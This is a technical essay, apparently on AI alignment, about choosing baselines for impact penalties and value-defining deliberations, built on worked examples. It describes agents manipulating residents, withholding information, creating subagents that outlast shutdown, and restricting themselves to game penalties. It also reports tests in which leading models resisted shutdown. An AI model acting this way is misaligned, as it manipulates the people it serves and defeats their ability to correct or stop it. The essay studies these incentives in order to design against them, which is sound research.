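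The usual repair is to compare forecasts. An *inaction rollout* is a forecast of what follows from a given state if the agent does nothing from then on. The penalty compares the rollout from the actual state with the rollout from the baseline state. Turner and his co-authors compare the two at a single later step, which misses effects that arrive after it. Krakovna and colleagues use a weighted average over all later steps, in which each state has a rollout value of

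(1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · V(the state after k null actions), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Suppose V is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it breaks, and γ is 0.9. If the agent has just put the vase on the belt, the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. If it hasn't, the value is 1. The agent is penalized for the difference of 0.81 as soon as it puts the vase down.

These forecasts assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that under this assumption, an agent about to jump can't count on being able to land. They suggest forecasting with a different policy, such as the one the agent is following.

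Rollouts also fail to cover delayed effects that the agent could still prevent. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to leave the house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Count a broken vase as a deviation of 1:

| | Leaves the door open | Closes the door behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts | 1 | 1, or 2 if the penalty counts any change |
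| Inaction baseline, judged at the end | 1 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized as soon as it opens the door, because the forecast already includes the broken vase. Closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce that penalty. Because a broken vase is the default once the door is open, saving it may even count as a new deviation. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a house whose door stayed shut, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

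### When undoing things is right

Closing the door is offsetting, like putting the vase back on the belt, because it undoes something the agent did, but here the offsetting is desirable. A baseline that resets after every action removes the agent's reason to undo anything, while a baseline fixed at the start rewards it for undoing everything. Designers choosing between them have to trade off penalising delayed effects against avoiding harmful offsetting.

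Krakovna originally concluded that the stepwise baseline was better, but she reversed this view in the 2020 paper. On AXRP she suggests keeping the inaction baseline and leaving harmful offsetting to the task reward. In the Vase gridworld, the agent gets 50 points for rescuing the vase and loses nothing if the vase breaks later. (In her first version of that gridworld, the agent repeatedly put the vase on the belt and took it off again to collect more reward.) If the agent instead got a point for every step at which the vase is whole, putting the vase back would avoid the 0.03β penalty but lose the point, leaving the agent worse off for any β below about 33.

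It's not clear how far this applies beyond vases. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raises the case of an AI that invents a cure for cancer. People want the cure for its effects, such as longer lives and what people do with them. These effects all depart from the inaction baseline, and nobody could list them all in a reward function. Krakovna agrees that this is difficult. She mentions resetting the baseline whenever the agent completes a task as one alternative, but calls it "a bit hacky".

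Lindner and colleagues also find the solution unsatisfactory. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore real side effects of the completed task. Many tasks have no point at which they are complete, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a new reason to avoid being shut down. They propose using a causal graph, which would let the agent offset effects that were only a means to the goal, such as an open door, but not effects that follow from the goal itself, such as an unbroken vase. They leave open how this would work for tasks without a distinct goal state.

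### An agent that restricts itself

Stuart Armstrong found another problem, which affects all three baselines. He imagines a robot that is rewarded only for standing on a blue button. Its attainable utility penalty uses one auxiliary goal, standing on a red button. The robot starts seven steps from the red button, but its direct route to the blue button passes within three steps of the red one, and being nearer makes the auxiliary goal easier to achieve.

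If the red button is worth 1 point, the discount is 0.9 and β is 1, the auxiliary goal is worth 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 at the start and 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 at the closest point. The starting-state and inaction baselines both compare the robot at every step with one that never left its starting square. If the direct route takes eight steps, four towards the red button and four away from it, the penalties along it add up to about 0.94.

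If the robot can disable some of its own movements so that the red button is always effectively seven steps away, it can avoid the penalty and take the direct route. It would give up some reward to restrict its later self in this way, even though its later self would not have pressed the button anyway.

An agent whose present preferences conflict with its later ones in this way is dynamically inconsistent, and others can exploit it by charging it for restrictions that don't benefit it. The calculation differs under the stepwise baseline, but the incentive remains, and it matters more once an agent can build other agents.

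### Sensitive environments

Lindner and colleagues raise a further difficulty for environments where small disturbances grow. A robot that crosses a room stirs the air, and in time the weather differs from what it would have been. Almost anything the robot does therefore has an enormous effect compared with an inaction baseline. If the penalty weight β is high, the agent does nothing at all. If the designers lower β until the agent acts, the penalty may be too weak to stop real harm. Better prediction makes this worse, because an agent that can foresee the distant results of each step will predict a large deviation from every one.

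Lindner and colleagues discuss one remedy, from a 2017 paper by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. The agent compares the probabilities of outcomes given its actions with their probabilities given inaction, rather than comparing two particular histories. The weather is equally unpredictable in both cases, so most of the difference in weather cancels out. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that implemented this.

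Even a perfect baseline wouldn't settle which deviations from it are bad. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste, and changing the penalty's weight, β, doesn't help. Krakovna has come to a similar view, saying on the AXRP podcast that a useful measure of impact probably can't be neutral about values and that designers would have to build in information about what people care about.

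### Impact penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled on a baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares the same candidates and chooses the stepwise baseline, on the grounds that the agent is penalized only once for each action and not at all for inaction. It makes this choice despite the door example, which Krakovna and colleagues had published more than four years earlier.

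Impact measures have also been hard to scale. The 2018 version of relative reachability computes reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical outside gridworlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures still apply only to relatively simple environments, because they depend on observing the state of the world and advanced agents work in settings that nobody can fully observe.

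Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, addresses the observation problem by applying attainable utility preservation to the agent's beliefs about the world. The penalty is the fourth of five ranked objectives, below deferring to humans, preserving access to the off switch and telling the truth. Its baseline is a symbolic inaction that the agent can't take and that by definition leaves the world unchanged. This baseline is convenient in a one-round game, but in a world that changes on its own it would work like the starting-state baseline in Sushi, which gave the agent a reason to stop the human from eating.

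Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. Some of their tests are text games without a null action, so there they use the option with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline. They say that specifying a baseline is "non-trivial" in some domains. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an objective of the same form, in which the agent maximises the outcome minus β times a rate of harm relative to a reference action. The designers can choose the reference action directly or take it from a baseline policy. Both papers replace "do nothing" with a baseline the designers pick for the application, which is practical but leaves open what to pick when the application is a society's long-term reflection.

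### Distance from the baseline and values from the baseline

Research on side effects uses the baseline as "a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behavior", as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it, and not as a standard for judging how well the agent performs. A deliberation that defines an AI's values does take that standard from its baseline world, and the actual world doesn't have to resemble that baseline world.

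Suppose the invented town's verdict under the inaction baseline is "parks". Nobody builds the parks in that world, because the agent that would have built them does nothing. A side-effect penalty would count each park in the actual town as a deviation, so an agent rewarded on completion would have a reason to dig the parks up afterwards. An agent that maximises the verdict has no such reason, because the deliberators rank outcomes with parks above outcomes without them. Offsetting could still occur if the deliberators put a high value on the world staying as it would have been without the agent, but it would then result from their values rather than the choice of baseline.

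The problem of the self-restricting robot doesn't carry over directly either, as long as the branch point is fixed. The robot lowered its penalty by changing what it could reach from its actual position, and a baseline verdict doesn't depend on the agent's actual position. Sensitivity to small disturbances does carry over, but it now makes the verdict harder to estimate, because small differences can grow over a deliberation that runs for years. It no longer stops the agent from acting, since the agent isn't penalized for diverging from the baseline world.

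Choosing a baseline for a deliberation raises the same problem of defining inaction. A gridworld includes a null action among its moves, but Krakovna says doing nothing is less well defined in the real world. Armstrong and Levinstein take it to mean that nobody ever turned the agent on. Krakovna and colleagues take it to mean a null action at every step, and they note that switching an agent off is hard to express as a policy in an environment that has no such action. These definitions can give different worlds because, as Lindner and colleagues observe, an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. Krakovna also worries that a world where the agent has always been idle diverges from the actual one over time, until comparing them hardly seems relevant. This is a serious concern for a deliberation, because the people who set the standard would be living in that less familiar world.

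Researchers also disagree about whether the baseline has to be safe. Lindner and colleagues say that it should represent a policy that does no harm, and that doing nothing can cause serious harm, for instance when driving a car. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say that the baseline only has to represent what happens by default. Bad things may happen in that baseline, but they don't count as the agent's side effects because the agent didn't cause them.

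Designers of a penalty can reasonably take the second view. Suppose an agent runs a town's water supply, which fails if the agent does nothing. A side-effect penalty would then not penalise the agent for a water shortage. If the town deliberates in the world where the agent does nothing, the deliberators have no water, and the agent then maximises whatever they conclude.

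## The agent runs but takes only null actions

In the simplest inactive baseline, the agent is on but outputs the null action at every step until the deliberation ends. History up to its first step is the same as in the actual world, so people have already paid for the machine, installed it and formed expectations about it. Always taking the null action is an ordinary policy, so designers can use it as the default policy in Armstrong's construction. They still have to decide what the null action is, which is harder outside a gridworld.

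### What a car does when its driver does nothing

An agent that drives a car could do nothing in several ways. It could keep repeating its last command, so the car holds its speed and steering angle. It could send no command, so the car coasts. Or it could be off, in which case a backup may take over. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a backup that gives the person in the car ten seconds to take control, then flashes the emergency lights, slows down and stops. Which of these has "the same effect as being off for that step" depends on how engineers built the car.

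The outcome also depends on when the null actions begin. If they begin before the trip, the car never leaves the garage. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human on a highway. The car is then already moving at the agent's first step, so doing nothing probably ends in a crash.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where taking the null action at any point leads to a crash. If a side-effect penalty compares the agent's outcome with that crash, the agent can spill coffee in the car without being penalised. Victoria Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a similar case on a straight road. Once the agent has accelerated, the null action keeps the car at a constant speed, so it runs a red light and hits a pedestrian.

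In the comments, Adam Shimi asks whether an impact measure should also judge the baseline, since the default outcome sometimes should happen and sometimes, as with the pedestrian, should not. Vika replies that the baseline only represents what happens by default, a point she and her colleagues also make in their 2020 paper. Specifying what should happen would usually require human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

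Shimi answers that killing someone by doing nothing still feels different from doing nothing and killing nobody. Vika thinks this intuition comes partly from the word "killing", which implies responsibility. She compares the inactive agent to one that nobody deployed, and says that if someone dies in the meantime, the death isn't part of the agent's impact.

That comparison works if the null actions begin before the agent has started anything. It is weaker if the agent is already driving a car at speed toward a red light, because an undeployed agent would not be in that position. As the example of the town without water showed, the designers of a deliberation have to decide what should happen by default.

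### Other default policies

One alternative to null actions is a competent routine. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better default for the car, but they note that such a routine is hard to define without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe, though this takes time and isn't always feasible.

If a town's water supply depends on the agent, a routine that keeps the water running is clearly better than inaction. But a routine can also influence the residents. Suppose it includes sending them an accurate report on rents the week before their meeting, which counted as a nudge in the earlier illustration. The probability q that the baseline verdict is "parks" is then 0.6, and the agent's expected score is 6.4 whatever it does. The agent gains nothing by nudging, but the designers have built a nudge into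 the default, and a designer who wanted housing could build in three nudges.

Another option is to train a "dumber" inaction policy to represent what would normally happen. Alexander Turner suggests this in a comment on Vika's post. A weak system might keep the water running without being able to persuade anyone. But it would have to be weak at persuasion in particular, and even a clumsy message could change q if it reached every resident each morning.

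The default could also be to hand every decision to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to judge an agent that can delegate any step to a human by comparing its performance with that of an agent that always delegates. Always delegating could also serve as a default policy for a deliberation. The human would drive the car, and engineers would run the town's pumps. This fails if people can no longer do the job, or if they built the agent because they never could.

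Armstrong names two natural choices for the default policy: doing nothing and pure learning. A pure learning policy tries only to learn the reward function, so it has no incentive to favor the one that is easiest to satisfy. It could also start a consultation that would never happen if the agent stayed idle. Armstrong thinks an unconstrained pure learner could be dangerous, which is a reason to confine it to the baseline world, where nobody actually encounters it. But he warns designers to be careful about the incentives of a badly defined learning process.

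This could go wrong in the town if the designers reward the learner for predicting the residents' verdict correctly. If it leaves them alone, it predicts "parks" and is right 80 per cent of the time. If it can nudge them in either direction, one nudge towards parks raises q from 0.8 to 1 and makes its prediction always right. The learner's reward doesn't depend on which verdict wins, but the learner has still changed the verdict that the actual agent will maximise. To prevent this, the designers could reward the learner for predicting what the residents would have said without it, but they would need another baseline to define that.

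### Default actions in accounts of harm

People who try to define harm have the same difficulty with "nothing". On the most widely accepted account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off had the agent not performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, note that this wording suggests a comparison with doing nothing. They let whoever asks the question choose a default action instead, and define the expected harm of an action as the average of

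max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the actual action).

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies but would have lived under the default. Richens and colleagues calculate this for both treatments with no treatment as the default. The table adds the results with treatment 1 as the default, assuming that treatment 2 kills patients at random.

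| What the doctor does | Harm if the default is no treatment | Harm if the default is treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.3 |
| Gives treatment 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives treatment 2 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

Doing nothing causes no harm if the default is no treatment, but more harm than either treatment if the default is treatment 1. Richens and colleagues think each default suits some situations. A bystander with no duty of care who does nothing fails to benefit the patient, while a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 harms the patient by withholding it. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default.

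Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse than both the default utility and some alternative outcome. Leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in a European country where they don't. The verdicts differ because the default utility differs, even though the events and their effects are the same in both places.

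They apply this to a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead. It will hit that car within eight seconds, too soon for the ten-second handover, so it steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Bob's utility is 0.5 after hitting the fence, at most 0 after hitting the car and 1 if he is unhurt. If the default utility is 1, the car harmed him. The manufacturer can reply that doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says he would have found a way out unhurt if the car had alerted him. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle this dispute, but they trace it to whether alerting Bob was one of the options. Under the definition Richens and colleagues use, the harm would be 0 if the default action is doing nothing and 0.5 if it is alerting Bob, assuming he would then have escaped unhurt.

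Beckers and colleagues object to default actions because the default itself can never count as harmful. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that any action is harmless compared with itself, and that the right comparison in this case is with no treatment.

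This is a good answer for harm, because a hospital can measure harm against several defaults and report all the results. An agent that maximises a verdict needs a single standard, so its designers must choose one default policy or a fixed mixture of several. A default utility doesn't help them either, because it is only a number, and a deliberation needs a world with people in it.

### Deliberating beside an idle machine

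Even where nobody depends on the machine, the deliberators may notice that it does nothing. Some formal models leave this out. In Carroll and colleagues' example of an AI that can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the null action returns him to his "natural" state within one step. That may be reasonable for a feed that stops showing him conspiracy videos, but if an expensive public machine never starts working, residents might try to repair it, replace it, or decide that they can't trust machines of this kind.

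So far, the illustration has assumed that an idle machine leaves the town's residents undisturbed and that q stays at 0.8. Suppose instead that there is an even chance they ignore the machine. Otherwise they treat it as a failed project and spend money on repairs, and some of them then favour housing because it would bring in more tax. If q is 0.6 in that case, then overall

q = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7,

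and the agent's expected score is 10 − 6 × 0.7 = 5.8. As before, nudging the actual residents doesn't change this score. But the verdict is no longer the one that undisturbed residents would have reached. At least a tenth of the time, the agent will build something they would not have chosen.

The bias could be worse for questions about AI. A deliberation about the long-term future would probably have to consider how much to entrust to machines. In the baseline world, the deliberators would know this agent mainly as one that never worked. The actual agent does work, but it would maximise a ranking made by people who had good reason to think it useless.

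Repairs make the baseline world stranger. The default policy takes the null action at every step, including after each repair, so technicians would keep finding working hardware that produces nothing. The residents might give up and build a different machine. If the null actions apply only to the original agent, the replacement can act. Suppose it has a cruder design and adopts whatever goal the residents give it at the meeting. It would then have a strong incentive to nudge them three times, leaving q at 0.2. The designers could extend the definition to cover every replacement, but then the deliberators would live in a world where advanced AI never works, for no apparent reason.

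One possible repair comes from the accounts of harm. Richens and colleagues sometimes change an action while blocking some of its effects. In one example, Alice robs Bob, and Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice hadn't. To find the harm Alice did directly, they ask what would have happened if she had not robbed him and Eve had still behaved as she actually did. Designers could similarly ask what the residents would conclude if the machine did nothing but their beliefs about it stayed as they actually are. But the agent's actual behaviour affects those beliefs, so the agent could again influence the verdict. The designers could avoid that by stipulating the beliefs, for example that the machine is working normally. The deliberators would then have to go on believing this for years while the machine did nothing.

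It may be simpler to make the agent's inaction unsurprising. If residents don't expect the machine to do anything until they have given their verdict, its null actions during the deliberation look planned. This suits a town that decides at step 3, but it suits a deliberation lasting decades less well, because people rarely build a machine and leave it unused for that long, and because the agent in the actual world is supposed to act before the deliberation ends.

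Designers can at least study how people react to null actions, because a real agent can take them. They could install the machine, have it do nothing for a month and watch what the residents do. Vika also notes that forecasting inaction requires only a partial model of the world, one that predicts what follows from the null action in each state. A month's trial would help build that model, but only if the residents didn't know it was a trial. Even then, it would reveal little about how they would treat a machine that had been idle for twenty years.

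## The agent is shut down at a chosen time

In this baseline, the agent runs normally and history goes as it actually went until a chosen time k. Somebody then shuts the agent down, it stays off, and the deliberation proceeds without it. Because the counterfactual world branches off at k, the deliberators remember seeing the agent work, unlike people in a baseline where it takes only null actions. They also live with whatever it built, discovered or broke before k.

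### What a later date costs

In the invented town, a shutdown at step k leaves the agent k chances to nudge the residents. Assume that the shutdown itself doesn't affect them. Each nudge lowers q, the probability that they choose parks, by 0.2, so the agent's best attainable expected score is

10 − 6(0.8 − 0.2k) = 5.2 + 1.2k.

| Shutdown step k | Steps at which a nudge changes the baseline verdict | Lowest q | Best expected score |
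|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0, 1 and 2 | 0.2 | 8.8 |

With k = 1, the agent nudges once and then has no reason to continue. With k = 3, the shutdown comes too late to protect anything, because the residents are already giving their verdict.

Armstrong's proof that the agent can't shift the expected verdict assumes a fixed default policy. Here the default policy copies the agent's own behaviour until the shutdown time k, so the proof covers only what the agent does from k onwards.

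### What a later date buys

In return, the deliberators know more, because the agent can help them until the shutdown. Their world is also more like the actual world, which makes their verdict easier to estimate and more relevant to the people it affects. Suppose the agent builds a house in its third year and a family moves in. If k falls in the first year, the deliberators don't know about the house, and they may rank outcomes without considering what would happen to anyone living there.

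But a later date doesn't give the agent a reason to help. Suppose it surveys the land at step 0 and finds that part of it floods. Suppose also that residents who knew this would choose parks with probability 0.95. With k = 0, they never find out. With k = 1, the agent could tell them, but its expected score would fall to 10 − 6 × 0.95 = 4.3. It can get 6.4 by not telling them about the flooding and nudging them towards housing.

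One way around this is to set k at the moment the agent receives the verdict as its goal. Until then it could do ordinary work under a different reward function, such as one that rewards accurate surveys. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe methods for a "seamless transition" between reward functions, in which the agent acts beforehand as if it didn't expect the change. The agent's early work would still influence the deliberators, perhaps strongly, but the agent wouldn't have chosen that work for its effect on the verdict.

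### Fixed dates and moving dates

If the designers fix the shutdown time k in advance, say at the start of 2030, the agent has a reason to steer people only until that day. But the baseline world differs more from the actual one as the years pass. Designers could instead let k move with the present, so that the agent's values always depend on what people would conclude if it stopped now.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of work on side effects, calls the corresponding world the *future inaction* baseline. This baseline requires only causal reasoning about the future, whereas one in which the agent stopped last year requires counterfactual reasoning, because the agent didn't stop then.

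In the town example, if the agent stops after two nudges, it can predict what the residents will decide by looking at similar towns that received two nudges. To work out what this town would have decided after only one, it needs to know how the residents' answer after one nudge is linked to their answer after two. Records from other towns can't establish that link, as with the nudged and unnudged answers discussed earlier.

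The drawback is that the baseline includes every nudge the agent has made before the shutdown time. The agent's incentives then depend on how its goals at different times fit together, especially when the shutdown time changes at every step.

Naiff and Goel also consider an intermediate option, in which the agent chooses a plan for the next τ steps and compares it with doing nothing over those steps. The agent may still have a reason to offset within that window, though they think short-term offsetting may be acceptable. Undoing changes from long ago is more dangerous because people may have made decisions that rely on them.

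For a deliberation, the equivalent would be a shutdown date that moves once a year. An agent that cared only about the current year's verdict couldn't improve its score by steering people. If it also cared about its score under next year's verdict, it would have a reason to steer people in December, just before the date moved, because the new baseline would include the effects.

A late shutdown can do damage by interrupting something people depend on, just as a null action can if it begins while a car is moving. A town that has relied on the agent for ten years may have scrapped the old water pumps it would have kept without the agent. A notice period would let the residents prepare, but the agent would still be running in the baseline world during that time, so the designers would have to specify what it does.

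### What outlasts a shutdown

The score of 6.4 for k = 1 depends on the agent's influence ending at shutdown. Suppose that at step 0 the agent nudges the residents and also sets an ordinary computer to send two more rent reports after the shutdown, at steps 1 and 2. The probability of parks then falls to 0.2, and the agent expects a score of 8.8, the same as with no protection.

Designers could define shutdown to include other systems the agent has created. *Human Control* (2023) counts an AI system as shut down only if any agents it has created (subagents) have also stopped. In its formal model, an agent may be unable to shut down because an earlier decision created subagents that resist correction. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses giving an AI the goal of being shut down, and warns that the AI might first launch other powerful systems to make sure it stays off.

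In a hypothetical world, designers can stipulate that every subagent stops at time k, but they still have to decide what counts as a subagent. If the agent rewrote the software for the town's pumps, stopping that software would cut off the water, but leaving it running would keep part of the agent's work in operation. People are even harder to classify. Naiff and Goel note that an agent that can't extend its own power might persuade a human to act for it. If the agent persuades a resident to campaign for housing, she will go on campaigning after the shutdown, and no sensible definition of a subagent would require stopping her.

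Whether a promise survives the shutdown depends on who has to keep it. If the agent arranged a contract between the town and a builder, the contract still binds both sides. If the agent promised to build cheap housing itself, the promise lapses at k, and the residents reach their verdict without the help they were counting on.

Only the agent's actions before the fixed shutdown date k can change the baseline verdict, so it has a reason to favour actions with slow effects that continue for the rest of the deliberation. For example, it might write a school textbook that shapes the people who will be deliberating twenty years later.

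### Imposed and chosen shutdowns

Designers also need to say why the agent stops. The shutdown is *imposed* if they stipulate that the agent turns off at time k for no reason that anyone in the baseline world could discover. It is *chosen* if people in that world decide to stop the agent.

If the shutdown is simply imposed at time k, the baseline world has the same history before k as the actual world. But if people in the baseline world choose to shut the agent down, they need a reason to do so. If they had no such reason in the actual world, the baseline world must differ from it before k to provide one.

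A chosen shutdown is also evidence about the people who chose it. Suppose half of all towns are suspicious of machines and choose parks with probability 0.9, and the other half are trusting and choose parks with probability 0.7. Suspicious towns shut the agent down 30 per cent of the time and trusting towns 10 per cent. Among towns that shut it down, three quarters are suspicious, so the probability of parks is

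0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.85.

An imposed shutdown is equally likely in either kind of town, so the probability stays at 0.8.

The residents also learn from a chosen shutdown. Suppose the agent has nudged them twice, so that q is 0.4, and officials then shut it down because its rent reports always seem to arrive before meetings. If the residents then discount one of the reports, q rises to 0.6. After an unexplained power failure, q would stay at 0.4. A chosen shutdown can therefore correct some of the agent's influence, but only if the officials noticed that influence.

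If people also choose the date, the agent can try to influence that choice. In the town, each step of delay is worth up to 1.2 points. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can affect whether somebody presses a shutdown button. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects without a shutdown will reliably try to prevent one. One of the assumptions is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button as such. Thorstad doesn't require agents to avoid causing shutdown requests, since encouraging one could be desirable if the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. But when the shutdown sets the baseline date, hastening it is another way to influence the verdict.

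People may also decide to shut an agent down but fail to do so. Thorstad reviews tests in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling them to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a follow-up by a Google DeepMind team, three leading models stopped resisting entirely when the researchers told them how to shut themselves down, or that a more capable system would replace them. These were narrow tests with no serious harm at stake. Still, designers who base k on a human decision have to stipulate that the decision takes effect, which makes the shutdown partly imposed.

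### The causal stop button

A proposal for a causal stop button scores the agent on how well it achieves its ordinary goal if nobody ever wants to stop it, and on whether it lets people stop it if somebody does. People's wishes are fixed by stipulation in both parts of the score, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

One objection raised against this proposal is that the agent might then respond only to imposed wishes. Suppose on Monday the agent would benefit from a shutdown and considers frightening people into pressing the button. It refrains, because a wish it caused doesn't count. On Tuesday its plans put people in danger, and they want to stop it. It caused this wish too, so by the same reasoning it can ignore them and lock the doors to the button.

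The proposal's author replied that the agent has no special ability to tell a wish the designers imposed from one people formed themselves. In training, the agent would follow its current policy, including anything that alarmed people, before the designers imposed a wish to stop it. It would therefore learn to give way even when people had their own reasons to stop it. And if people already want to stop the agent, imposing that wish changes nothing.

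The objector doubted that this training would carry over to the real world, where a capable agent would notice that people's wishes respond to its behaviour. He later accepted that the proposal had the core of a good idea, but noted that the agent would be acting on a false assumption. Someone could win money from it by betting that people will want to stop it once it starts to act alarmingly.

A baseline verdict avoids this last problem. The agent can know that nobody shut it down at k and still estimate what people would have concluded if somebody had. But defining the agent's goal in terms of a hypothetical shutdown doesn't make it accept a real one. If people in the actual world try to switch it off, it has no reason to cooperate unless it thinks the baseline verdict favours cooperating.

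A lottery could make an imposed shutdown easier to explain. Armstrong and O'Rourke use chance this way for their concert robot, and call the method the causal counterfactual. A human checks the ID of one customer in a hundred at random, and the robot's reward for serving drinks depends only on customers whom the human checked. The robot gains nothing by handing out wristbands, so it serves those it believes are adults. A town could likewise install a switch with a small chance of turning the agent off for good at k, and define the verdict as what the residents would conclude if that happened. Residents who knew about the lottery would have no reason to think the agent had been shut down for misbehaving. The agent could still influence them before k, and the town would risk actually losing it.

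### Counterfactuals in work on corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if it doesn't resist correction or shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reverses the usual counterfactual by scoring the agent on the reward it would expect if it could prevent changes to its goal at no cost. The agent gets this score whether or not its goal changes, so it gains nothing by preventing a change. This keeps the agent open to correction, but it doesn't determine what people would value without the agent's influence.

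Another proposed measure of corrigibility does use people's values in a world without that influence. It multiplies a score for how much the agent empowers people by the similarity between the values they end up with and those they would have had if the agent had done nothing. Its author has since discarded the formalism because its definition of power could reward an agent for ruining the world. The comparison of values also discourages the agent from teaching people the history of philosophy, since that might change their minds, and from protecting them against manipulation by others. If people would have replaced the idle agent with a new one that changed their values, the original agent has a reason to make the same change itself.

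One suggested fix is a very short interruption. Every minute, the agent would have a tiny chance, decided by a quantum coin, of freezing for that minute. People's values after one frozen minute would be almost the same as they are now, so they could serve as a standard for an agent that should respect current values. But a deliberation takes far longer than a minute, and an agent that comes back on can resume steering it. If the town's agent is off only at step 1, it can still nudge the residents at steps 0 and 2 and expect a score of 7.6, so the shutdown has to last until the residents give their verdict.

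## The agent was never built or never switched on

Before it is shut down, the agent can influence the people who will reach the verdict. Designers can avoid this by placing the deliberation in a world where the agent never runs. This baseline world branches off before the agent's first action, so nothing the agent does can become part of that world's history.

There are at least three such worlds, and they branch off at different dates:

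| Version | Branch point | What the deliberators live with |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches the agent on | The launch | A finished machine that cost money and does nothing |
| Nobody builds the agent | The decision to build it | Unspent money, and perhaps years of argument about whether to build it |
| Nobody has such technology | An earlier discovery, perhaps decades back | A different economy and a different recent history |

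If nobody switches the agent on, the residents still have an idle machine to explain, much as they do when it takes only null actions. If nobody builds it, they may still have planned around it. A town might put off building homes for years because it expects a machine to build them cheaply. If the machine never arrives, the residents begin their deliberation with a housing shortage. The designers can prevent that expectation by removing the whole technology from the baseline world, but then they have to change much more history.

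They also have to define "switched on". Developers run an AI system many times in training and testing before they release it, and it can affect people during those runs. If a trial version of the town's agent sends the residents one rent report, a baseline that branches off at the release includes the report's effect, so the probability q that the residents choose parks is 0.6 instead of 0.8.

### A random event at the switch

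In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) describe a physical device that gives "never switched on" a definite meaning. The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. Their baseline is the probability distribution over worlds given ¬X. For a deliberation, the equivalent would be P(R | ¬X), the probability that the deliberators reach verdict R given that the gas blocked the signal. A conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely its condition is, so the builders can keep X almost certain and still have a baseline.

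The event should be random because a cancelled launch, like a chosen shutdown, is evidence about the town. Suppose the designers instead define the baseline by looking at towns that cancelled their machine. A fifth of the towns that go ahead are in debt, but three fifths of the towns that cancel are. Towns in debt choose parks with probability 0.4, because they need the tax from housing, and other towns choose parks with probability 0.9. To *condition* on cancellation is to look at the kind of town that cancels:

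q = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6.

To *intervene* is to take the actual town, which went ahead, and remove the machine without changing the town's finances:

q = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.8.

The gas is equally likely to block the signal whether or not a town has debts, so conditioning on a blocked signal also gives 0.8. The designers don't have to work out why a town might have cancelled.

*Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015) generalizes this by defining the counterfactual through a chance event that the AI can't manipulate, such as a chaotic process or a recorded result that nobody has revealed yet. This is easy to arrange at a launch because the event is over before the AI runs.

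In a comment on Armstrong's post, Christiano argued against conditioning on extremely unlikely events, because doing so can lead an AI to strange beliefs and because the result depends heavily on what people do in a situation they thought would practically never arise. He wrote that if a button that works 99.999999 per cent of the time fails, people will probably panic and turn the machine off anyway.

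Both problems could affect the town. Suppose the gas blocks one launch in a million, while someone secretly sabotages one in a hundred thousand. When the machine doesn't start, sabotage is ten times more likely to be the cause than the gas. The designers can tell the agent that the gas was to blame, but the residents in the baseline world don't know this and may spend their deliberation looking for a saboteur. If the gas blocked one launch in a hundred, it would be a thousand times more likely to be the cause than sabotage, but the builders would have to accept a 1 per cent risk of losing the machine.

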